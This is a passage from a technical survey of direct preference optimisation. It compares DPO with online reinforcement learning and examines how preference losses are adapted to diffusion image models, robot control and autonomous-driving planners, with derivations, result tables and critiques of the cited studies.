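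Zhou and colleagues also claim that OffSeeker is competitive with 30-billion-parameter agents trained online. It matches several older ones, but the strongest agents of that size score far higher. Online reinforcement learning after imitation raised the scores of one of them, WebSailor-V2, by 8.1 points on GAIA and 15.8 on the Chinese BrowseComp. The same step changed three of DeepDive-9B's scores by only −0.6, 0.7 and 3.0 points. These agents differ in size and training data, so the figures don't show a typical gain for either approach.

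The argument about cost is stronger. In Zhou and colleagues' trial, 50 steps of online training cost about 350 dollars in search fees and took 20 to 30 minutes per step. They put OffSeeker's training cost at zero, but that excludes the cost of the searches needed to build the dataset. For other agents, they assume 15 searches per task at a dollar per thousand searches. At those rates, the searches for the 33,000 imitation trajectories alone would cost about 500 dollars. But other researchers can reuse the dataset without paying for those searches again.

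OffSeeker's pairs are fixed, but they come from the agent as it was just before DPO began. Its results therefore support training on one batch of the policy's own attempts, but provide little evidence about comparisons collected from unrelated systems.

### Separating the loss from the data

Most studies comparing offline DPO with online reinforcement learning change both the loss and the data. Zhang and Ying's grid experiment separated the two by keeping DPO's loss and refreshing only the preference comparisons. This closed nearly all of the gap between DPO and two-stage training, so most of the difference in that experiment came from which policy generated the data.

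Multi-turn DPO's rounds on mathematics problems are another example of *iterative DPO*, which collects new pairs from the current policy after each round. They don't isolate the effect of fresh data because the problems and the reference policy changed too.

Several recent studies compare DPO with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an online method that samples a group of answers to each prompt, scores them, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) trained a model to produce audio settings in a strict format and varied $\beta$ from 0 to 1. On unfamiliar test requests, every output from the GRPO model had a valid format, even with no KL penalty, whereas with DPO the format broke down at low $\beta$. The paper attributes this to unsupervised changes in outputs that do not appear in the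 pairs, which is the coverage problem. But GRPO training also gave a reward of −1 for every invalid output, which provides information about formatting that a preference between two valid outputs does not contain.

*Stability of Preference Alignment for Multi-Turn Control with LLM Policies*, a 2025 workshop paper, compared four training methods on tasks with many steps: DPO, GRPO, contrastive preference optimization (a relative of DPO) and a version of GRPO with an added term for imitating demonstrations. The language models controlled movement in a grid world written as tokens and shared control of a car in a racing task that required planning far ahead.

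In the study, DPO and its relative could make the policy worse when the data had no valid negatives, meaning losing examples that really are bad. Both methods also had trouble recovering the different good behaviours of a pre-trained model. Adding imitation to GRPO made it more robust in some of the multi-turn settings.

The first two problems could arise from the loss even with fresh data. If one good attempt overtakes on the left and another on the right, forcing a preference between them still lowers the probability of one. GRPO would give both attempts the same score and leave their probabilities about equal. A better dataset for DPO would leave such pairs out, much as Razin and colleagues filtered out pairs of refusals.

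### What fresh attempts do not fix

A policy trained online can also drift from its reference policy. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) trained a small language model on a dialogue dataset with several online methods. With GRPO and no penalty for drift, the KL divergence from the reference rose from about 0.25 to 0.74 over 400 iterations. PPO finished at 0.43. GRPO's reward remained competitive, so the drift had not visibly ruined the model, but a policy that drifts further depends more on the reward model's accuracy on unfamiliar answers.

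Repeated rounds of preference training carry a related risk. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses training in which each new policy generates the next round's data and becomes the next reference. Under some settings, the policy keeps oscillating or loses nearly all variety in its answers. Other settings guarantee stability. The paper also extends its analysis to DPO.

A policy also can't learn from fresh attempts about behaviour it never produces. If success requires the right choice at each of 20 steps and the policy makes each choice correctly half the time, only about one attempt in a million succeeds. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) tested how much the starting model matters by running preference training before or after distillation, which compresses a model into a smaller one. Preference training worked better before distillation, when the reference model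 still covered a wider range of good outputs. This held for PPO and GRPO as well as for DPO on a fixed dataset.

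## Uses in image generation, robotics and driving

Every loss so far contains the probability that a policy gives to its own behaviour. Language models can compute this probability exactly, but most image generators and some robot controllers cannot. Outside language, a direct method may therefore have to find a probability it can compute, as well as deal with the normalising terms.

### From an image to its denoising path

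A *diffusion model* makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each of $T$ steps. Write $c$ for the text prompt, $x_T$ for the starting noise and $x_0$ for the finished image. At each step the model draws a slightly cleaner image from a normal distribution whose centre a neural network predicts, so the probability of a single step is easy to compute. But many different paths lead to the same image, and the probability of the image is an integral over all of them:

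$$p_\theta(x_0\mid c)=\int p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)\,dx_{1:T}$$

Here $x_{0:T}$ is the whole path. Nobody can compute this integral for a realistic model. Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* that training on it would also mean passing gradients back through the whole chain of steps, which takes a lot of memory.

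Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues developed for text-to-image models, moves the reward from the image to the path. It supposes that each path has a reward $R(x_{0:T},c)$, and that an image's reward is the average of $R$ over the paths that could have produced it. The penalty moves to the path too, where it is at least as large:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{0:T}\mid c)\big)\ \ge\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_0\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0\mid c)\big)$$

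The path penalty is larger because it also penalizes the model for reaching the same image by a different route, so the new objective is a lower bound on the old one. If $R$ depends only on the finished image, the bound is tight at the optimum, since the optimal solution to both objectives is then to multiply the reference probability of each image by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescale.

The best distribution over paths has the familiar form:

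$$p^*(x_{0:T}\mid c)=\frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{0:T}\mid c)\,e^{R(x_{0:T},c)/\beta}$$

Each prompt has one $Z(c)$, which cancels when people compare two images made for the same prompt.

This formula treats the whole path as one choice, including the starting noise, which the model does not choose. In the more careful multi-step derivation, the next state is whatever the model has just drawn, so transitions are deterministic and the intermediate values cancel. But two images usually start from different noise, so the difference between the winner's and the loser's $V^*(x_T)$ is left over. This difference should be small, because a diffusion model learns from images with so much noise added that almost nothing of the original remains. The starting noise therefore carries very little information about the finished image, and every starting point has nearly the same soft value.

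### The bound, the approximation and the loss

A preference dataset contains finished images but not the paths behind them, so Diffusion-DPO averages over the possible paths. Write $\ell$ for the path's implicit reward, $\beta\log(p_\theta/p_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The loss is then

$$\mathcal L=-\mathbb E\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\mathbb E_{\text{paths}}\big[\ell(x^w_{0:T})-\ell(x^l_{0:T})\big]\Big)\Big]$$

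*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) shows how to make this computable with Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function's value at the average. Since $-\log\sigma$ is convex, moving the inner average outside it gives an upper bound on the loss, which a program can estimate from one sampled path per image. The implicit reward of a path is a sum over its $T$ steps, so applying the inequality again lets the program pick one step at random and multiply its contribution by $T$, instead of running the network at every step.

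The bound can be loose. Suppose each path has two steps, and the winner's implicit reward is 1.5 higher than the loser's at one step and 0.5 lower at the other. The total lead is 1, so the exact loss is 0.31. Sampling one step and doubling its difference gives a lead of 3 or −1, and the average loss is 0.68. The second bound is exact only when every step contributes the same amount. Training therefore pushes the contributions towards equality, although the optimal policy may need them to differ.

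Sampling a path that the model would have taken to an existing image is intractable, so Diffusion-DPO instead adds noise to the finished image, as in ordinary diffusion training. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) describes this *forward process* as an approximation to the model's own paths. With this approximation, the resulting loss is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the original loss.

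The last step turns probabilities into errors. *Diffusion-RPO* (2024) works through the algebra for one step. The log-probability of a draw from a normal distribution is a constant minus its scaled squared distance from the centre, and the constants cancel in the ratio to the reference. Diffusion networks usually predict the noise $\epsilon$ in an image, so the distance becomes a prediction error. With $e_\theta(x_t)=\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\|^2$, the final loss is

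$$\mathcal L_{\text{Diffusion-DPO}}=-\mathbb E\Big[\log\sigma\Big(-\beta T\omega_t\big[e_\theta(x^w_t)-e_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w_t)-e_\theta(x^l_t)+e_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l_t)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

where $\omega_t$ is a weight for the noise level that developers often treat as constant. Training makes the network better than its reference at removing noise from preferred images, relative to rejected ones. As with text, only the difference matters, so the loss can fall while the network gets worse at denoising both. (*Direct Unlearning Optimization* prints the reference's error on the rejected image with the opposite sign. The bracket would then not be zero at the start of training, when the two networks are identical.)

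### Ranking good images above the model's own

Wu and colleagues argue that a pair teaches little when both of its images are good or both are bad. Their method, Diffusion-DRO, instead ranks a set of good images above the images that the model currently makes. Its basic loss for a single denoising step is

$$\big\|\bar\epsilon-\epsilon_\phi(\bar x_t,c,t)\big\|^2-\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\phi(x_t,c,t)\big\|^2$$

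where $\phi$ is the model in training, $\theta$ is a recent copy of it, $\bar x_t$ is a good image with noise $\bar\epsilon$ added, and $x_t$ is a partly denoised image from the copy. The first term is ordinary training on the good images. The second pushes the model away from what its copy would have predicted, and the program updates the copy at regular intervals. The good images and the model's own share their prompts, so $Z(c)$ cancels.

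Because the basic loss contains no $\sigma$, Wu and colleagues can move the average over paths without using Jensen's inequality. But in practice they stop training on an example once its margin passes a threshold. This cut-off is also nonlinear, so strictly the advantage applies only to the version without it. The method still relies on the forward process for the good images.

Wu and colleagues selected the 500 training images with the highest HPSv2 scores from Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset. HPSv2 is an automatic estimate of human preference, so no user picked these images, although the paper's title refers to "implicit user feedback". The researchers then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and judged the results with four other automatic scores. The table gives the percentage of test prompts for which Diffusion-DRO's image had the higher score.

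| Opponent | PickScore | Aesthetic score | CLIP score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 87.8 | 85.2 | 48.4 | 88.6 |
| The same, fine-tuned on the good images | 71.2 | 58.0 | 66.4 | 57.8 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 78.4 | 83.2 | 41.4 | 84.2 |
| Diffusion-DPO, starting from the fine-tuned model | 64.0 | 55.0 | 59.0 | 56.2 |

Diffusion-DRO's lead over Diffusion-DPO shrinks on three of the four scores when both methods learn from the good images, so the lead came largely from the choice of images rather than the loss. Diffusion-DRO did worse than the published Diffusion-DPO model on the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. Human judges preferred Diffusion-DRO's images to those of the stronger Diffusion-DPO model 56.7 per cent of the time, and to Stable Diffusion's 75 per cent of the time.

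### Probabilities for a robot's movements

A robot's action is often a list of continuous numbers, such as how far to move the gripper in each direction. A common solution is for the network to predict the centre $\mu_\theta(s)$ of a normal distribution with a fixed spread $\varsigma$, which gives

$$\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=-\frac{\|a-\mu_\theta(s)\|^2}{2\varsigma^2}+\text{constant}$$

The constants cancel between two segments of equal length. A preference loss then shifts the predicted movements towards those in the preferred segment and away from those in the other, much as Diffusion-DPO does with predicted noise. Some large robot models instead divide each movement into small bins and write it as tokens, so they can compute probabilities exactly, as a language model does.

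*Diffusion policies* generate several future movements at once by denoising, so the probability of a movement, like that of an image generated by denoising, is an intractable integral. The preference loss in *GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) contains the probability of each action, so a diffusion policy would need a bound like Diffusion-DPO's, although the paper describes the method as easy to adapt to such policies.

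### Clips compared by a vision-language model

If judgments follow regret, Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) needs no cancellation, so it can train on clips that start anywhere. Its first tests used labels calculated from a trained policy. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) replaced these with judgments from Gemini, a model that reads images and text. The paper's method, PLARE, draws two segments at random from recorded attempts and shows Gemini the first, middle and last frame of each, with a task description such as "to open the drawer". Gemini first describes and compares the two sequences, and a second prompt turns its answer into a label. Labelling 10,000 pairs took about ten hours.

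The tests used four of the simulated MetaWorld tasks from the CPL study, with the same 2,500 recorded attempts per task. The main competing method, RL-VLM-F, fitted a reward model to the same Gemini labels and then ran Implicit Q-Learning. The figures are percentages of successful attempts.

| Training | Drawer Open | Sweep Into | Plate Slide | Door Open | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 61.5 | 49.3 | 39.1 | 57.5 | 51.9 |
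| Reward model, Gemini's labels | 67.4 | 65.1 | 49.0 | 65.2 | 61.7 |
| CPL, Gemini's labels (PLARE) | 84.9 | 65.5 | 58.7 | 70.9 | 70.0 |
| CPL, calculated labels | 87.0 | 84.0 | 57.0 | 85.0 | 78.3 |

Luu and colleagues tried several dropout rates for PLARE on each task and reported the best result. Dropout switches off part of the network at random during training, which limits how closely the policy fits wrong labels. With one rate for all four tasks, PLARE still averages 68.7, so tuning explains little of its lead. PLARE also trained in 0.4 hours, compared with 1.3 for the reward-model method.

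Gemini's labels agreed with the calculated ones about 70 per cent of the time on three tasks and 81 per cent on Plate Slide. On the three tasks with similar agreement, using Gemini's labels instead of calculated ones lowered CPL's score by very different amounts: 2 points on Drawer Open, 14 on Door Open and 18 on Sweep Into. Random errors would mostly weaken the preferences without reversing them, whereas consistent errors could lead the policy to learn the wrong behaviour. For example, a judge who favours whichever clip ends closer to the goal would favour a clip that ended closer only because it started closer. Luu and colleagues measured how often Gemini was wrong but not whether its errors followed such a rule.

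PLARE was also tested on a real robot arm, which was trained to pick up a banana and open a drawer using 100 recorded attempts and 1,000 comparisons made by Gemini. PLARE had the highest success rate on both tasks, but each method had only ten trials.

### Whole attempts at a task

GRAPE trains *vision-language-action models*, which take an instruction and a camera image and produce movements. Its loss adds up the log-ratios of all the actions in an attempt, as the multi-step form of DPO does. The derivation therefore needs both attempts to start in the same state, run to the end and have deterministic transitions. Zhang and colleagues state the first condition, but their algorithm ranks all attempts at a task and pairs the best few with the worst few. Unless someone resets the scene exactly, a cup may be within easy reach in one attempt and behind a bowl in the other. (They also write the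 normalising term as $Z(\zeta)$, a function of the trajectory $\zeta$. Such a term would not cancel at all.)

No person compares the attempts. A vision-language model divides the task into stages, such as grasping an object and then placing it, and finds key points in the image. A language model then writes a cost function for each stage, which might measure the distance between the gripper and the object. The score of an attempt is a weighted sum of three parts:

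$$\lambda_1\log\pi(\zeta)+\lambda_2\prod_i e^{-C_i}+\lambda_3\,\mathbb{1}[\text{success}]$$

Here $C_i$ is the cost of stage $i$. Because of the product, a serious failure at any stage lowers the second part for the whole attempt. The first part favours attempts to which the policy already assigns high probability. Zhang and colleagues include it for stability, but it also rewards existing behaviour. After each round of training, the new policy produces the attempts for the next round.

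The real-robot tests of GRAPE covered 30 tasks, some of which involved unfamiliar objects, surroundings or instructions. All the models below learned from the same demonstrations, and the last three started from OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Success on familiar tasks | Success on all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Octo, imitation only | 20.0 | 5.7 |
| OpenVLA, imitation only | 45.0 | 32.3 |
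| OpenVLA, DPO on single steps | 50.0 | 39.3 |
| OpenVLA, GRAPE | 67.5 | 50.3 |

The lead of 11 points over single-step DPO amounts to about 33 more successes in 300 attempts. In simulation, GRAPE's success rate was higher than that of imitation-trained OpenVLA by a relative 46 per cent on one benchmark, but only 7 per cent on another. Changing the cost functions to emphasise safety reduced collisions by 37 per cent. These results support learning from whole attempts, but they do not show how much the mismatched starts affected training, or how much luck did, as when a badly held cup happens not to slip and the attempt still counts as a success.

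### Learning the environment before the preferences

Robotics datasets often contain many recordings but few preference comparisons. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses the recordings to learn how actions lead to later states, before anyone specifies a task. Its method, FB-PbRL, trains two networks, $F$ and $B$, that each output a vector of a few hundred numbers. The product $F(s,a,z)^\top B(s',a')$ estimates how often a robot pursuing the task described by the vector $z$ will reach $(s',a')$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. This estimate gives later visits less weight and is relative to how common $(s',a')$ is in the recordings.

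The soft or ordinary value of an action depends only on which situations follow and what they are worth. If $z$ is the average of $B(s',a')\,r(s',a')$ over the recordings, the Q-value is therefore

$$Q(s,a)=F(s,a,z)^\top z$$

The policy picks the action with the highest Q-value. Specifying a new task now only requires a new $z$, which comparisons can supply. Let $\bar B(\tau)$ be the average of $B$ over a segment. If the outputs of $B$ are uncorrelated and have equal scale, as pre-training encourages, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, then the Bradley–Terry model for segments of equal length becomes

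$$P(\tau^+\succ\tau^-)=\sigma\Big(z^\top\big[\bar B(\tau^+)-\bar B(\tau^-)\big]\Big)$$

up to a scale factor. With $B$ fixed, finding $z$ is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck at a poor local solution.

FB-PbRL fits a reward, $B(s,a)^\top z$, to people's choices in the usual way, although Yang and colleagues describe it as learning without a reward model. It does avoid a separate reward network. It also needs no cancellation, because $F$ accounts for everything that may follow and averages over random transitions. However, it assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features learned before the task was known, so a second stage adjusts both networks along with $z$. In practice, the loss uses the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which lies between −1 and 1, so the predicted preference cannot exceed $\sigma(2)$, or 88 per cent. This prevents an exact fit to strong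 preferences, although the direction of $z$ can still be right.

The main tests covered 16 simulated control tasks in four groups. For each task, a program labelled 2,000 comparisons using the true returns. DPPO has no reward model, while OPRL fits reward models and selects which pairs to have labelled. Another version of FB-PbRL used the same pre-training with an ordinary reward network. The table gives average returns, which can reach about 1,000 on each task.

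| Tasks | DPPO | OPRL | Pre-training with a reward network | FB-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 202.3 | 276.4 | 536.6 | 621.7 |
| Walker | 242.3 | 253.8 | 600.6 | 762.9 |
| Quadruped | 309.1 | 631.1 | 714.1 | 846.9 |
| PointMass | 16.3 | 337.5 | not tested | 570.8 |

Much of FB-PbRL's improvement over OPRL comes from pre-training. A version that combines pre-training with a reward network achieves about three-quarters of that improvement on the Cheetah tasks and two-thirds on the Walker tasks, but only two-fifths on the Quadruped tasks. FB-PbRL's lead over this version is better evidence than its lead over OPRL that fitting $z$ directly helps.

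Pre-training cannot replace missing data. FB-PbRL scored 6.2 on the PointMass task of reaching the bottom-right corner, against 53.2 for OPRL, and Yang and colleagues attribute this to how little of the recorded data came from that area. On the Quadruped tasks, by contrast, cutting the number of comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance by only about 10 per cent.

FB-PbRL's advantage was less consistent in three smaller tests with human labels than in tests with calculated ones. On two datasets of a robot hand turning a pen, it scored 70.2 against DPPO's 76.3 on one and 89.0 against 75.1 on the other. On a button-pressing task, it succeeded 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 70.0 per cent for LiRE, a reward-model method that did poorly on both pen datasets.

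### Safety labels and reward models in robotics

People may care about whether a segment is safe as well as which of two segments is better. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, add a safe or unsafe label for each segment to CPL. Their method, PRESA, scores a segment by its sum of log-ratios minus the average sum across the data. A loss like KTO's then raises the scores of safe segments and lowers those of unsafe ones. PRESA treats this safety loss as a constraint while CPL learns from the comparisons. They report that its policies are safer and earn higher rewards than those from competing methods, on both simulated and human feedback.

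However, the two kinds of label may measure different things. If a segment starts when a robot is already about to hit someone, braking hard is the best action and has no regret. But if the robot still makes contact, a person would reasonably label the segment unsafe, and training would make braking less likely. A single average for the whole dataset cannot correct for the segment's bad start.

Other robotics researchers still train reward models. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two stages in order to use established reinforcement-learning algorithms, and reports strong results on MetaWorld with as few as ten well-chosen comparisons. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons from earlier tasks to train a reward model for a new one, even on a robot with a different body. A policy's log-ratios would be harder to reuse this way because they refer to one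 particular robot's movements.

### Choosing a trajectory in traffic

A driving system can avoid most of these difficulties by planning a few seconds ahead and treating the whole plan as one action. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) groups recorded human driving into 8,192 typical trajectories, each giving the car's position and heading at eight moments over four seconds. A network receives camera images, laser measurements, the car's speed and a navigation command, and assigns a probability to every trajectory. These probabilities are exact, but the car can choose only from the fixed list.

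For each recorded scene, a simulator scores a trajectory on collisions, staying on the road, progress, time to a possible collision, and comfort:

$$\text{score}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area. Because the score multiplies the other terms by these two, a serious collision can bring it to zero. EP, TTC and C stand for progress, time to collision and comfort. A trajectory that makes 80 per cent of the possible progress and is otherwise perfect scores about 0.92.

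Before using preferences, Shang and colleagues train the network to match a target distribution:

$$p(a)=\frac{\text{similarity}(a)^{0.1}\times\text{score}(a)}{\sum_{a'}\text{similarity}(a')^{0.1}\times\text{score}(a')}$$

where similarity measures how close the trajectory is to what the human driver did. This is the formula for the best policy under a penalty, if the reference policy is proportional to $\text{similarity}^{0.1}$ and $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of the score. The denominator is the partition function, and with only 8,192 trajectories a computer can simply add it up. DPO is therefore not needed here to avoid an impossible sum. Shang and colleagues add it because they find it hard to satisfy both goals, human likeness and safety, with one target.

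In the DPO stage, the program draws 1,024 trajectories from the current policy for each scene. The winner is the one with the highest probability under the target distribution. The loser is the trajectory closest to the human driver's among those with a safety score below 0.3, so the network learns to reject plans that look human but are dangerous. Both trajectories come from the same scene and each is a single action, so they share one normalising term, as two answers to one prompt do. Because the trajectory with the higher target probability always wins, DPO alone would keep widening the gap between the two. Shang and colleagues add a KL penalty to prevent this and continue training on the target distribution.

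NAVSIM, the benchmark that supplied the scenes, gives the average safety score out of 100.

| Training | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| Target distribution only | 88.8 |
| With DPO, lowest-rated trajectory as loser | 89.3 |
| With DPO, unsafe trajectory closest to the winner as loser | 89.7 |
| With DPO, unsafe trajectory closest to the human's as loser | 90.0 |

The best earlier methods that also used sensor data scored 88.1 and 88.0. An earlier planner given perfect information about its surroundings scored 89.1, and human drivers scored 94.8. DPO added 1.2 points, more than half of which came from choosing better losing examples for the training pairs. Training and testing used the same scoring rule, so the gain shows that DPO improved that score. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed formula cannot cover every danger on the road.

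NAVSIM is also non-interactive, so other road users move as they did in the recording, whatever the car does. Each trajectory therefore has one known outcome. In real traffic, the outcome depends on how others react. Suppose a car can merge ahead of another driver, who brakes in time nine times out of ten. Merging scores 1 if the driver brakes in time and 0 if the cars collide, so it averages 0.90, while waiting always scores 0.92. Waiting is better on average, but merging wins 90 per cent of comparisons between single outcomes, so DPO would learn to merge. Random transitions caused the same bias in the earlier gamble. A simulator could avoid it by averaging each plan's score over many possible reactions before choosing the winner.

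Shang and colleagues also tested DriveDPO on Bench2Drive, where a simulated car drives 220 short routes among other road users. DriveDPO completed 30.6 per cent of the routes successfully, compared with 30.0 per cent for the best of the other methods, a difference of about one route. They did not report results for a version without DPO on this benchmark, so it is unclear whether preference training helps when other road users react to the car.

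### The settings side by side

Only Diffusion-DPO and the smaller FB-PbRL tests in this table learned directly from human comparisons.

| Method | Comparison | Condition met by construction | Approximation or assumption | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | Two images | Same prompt, deterministic transitions | Bound on the path loss, forward process, equal soft values for different starting noise | People |
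| Diffusion-DRO | Good images and the model's own | Same prompts | Forward process for the good images | Automatic preference score |
| PLARE | Two segments | Equal length | Gemini judges by regret | Gemini |
| GRAPE | Two whole attempts | Same task, complete attempts | Same starting state, deterministic transitions | Generated costs, success and the policy's own probabilities |
| FB-PbRL | Two segments | Equal length, no cancellation needed | Reward is a weighted sum of learned features | True returns in the main tests, people in three others |
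| DriveDPO | Two planned trajectories | Same scene, one decision | Other road users do not react | Known driving score and similarity to a human driver |
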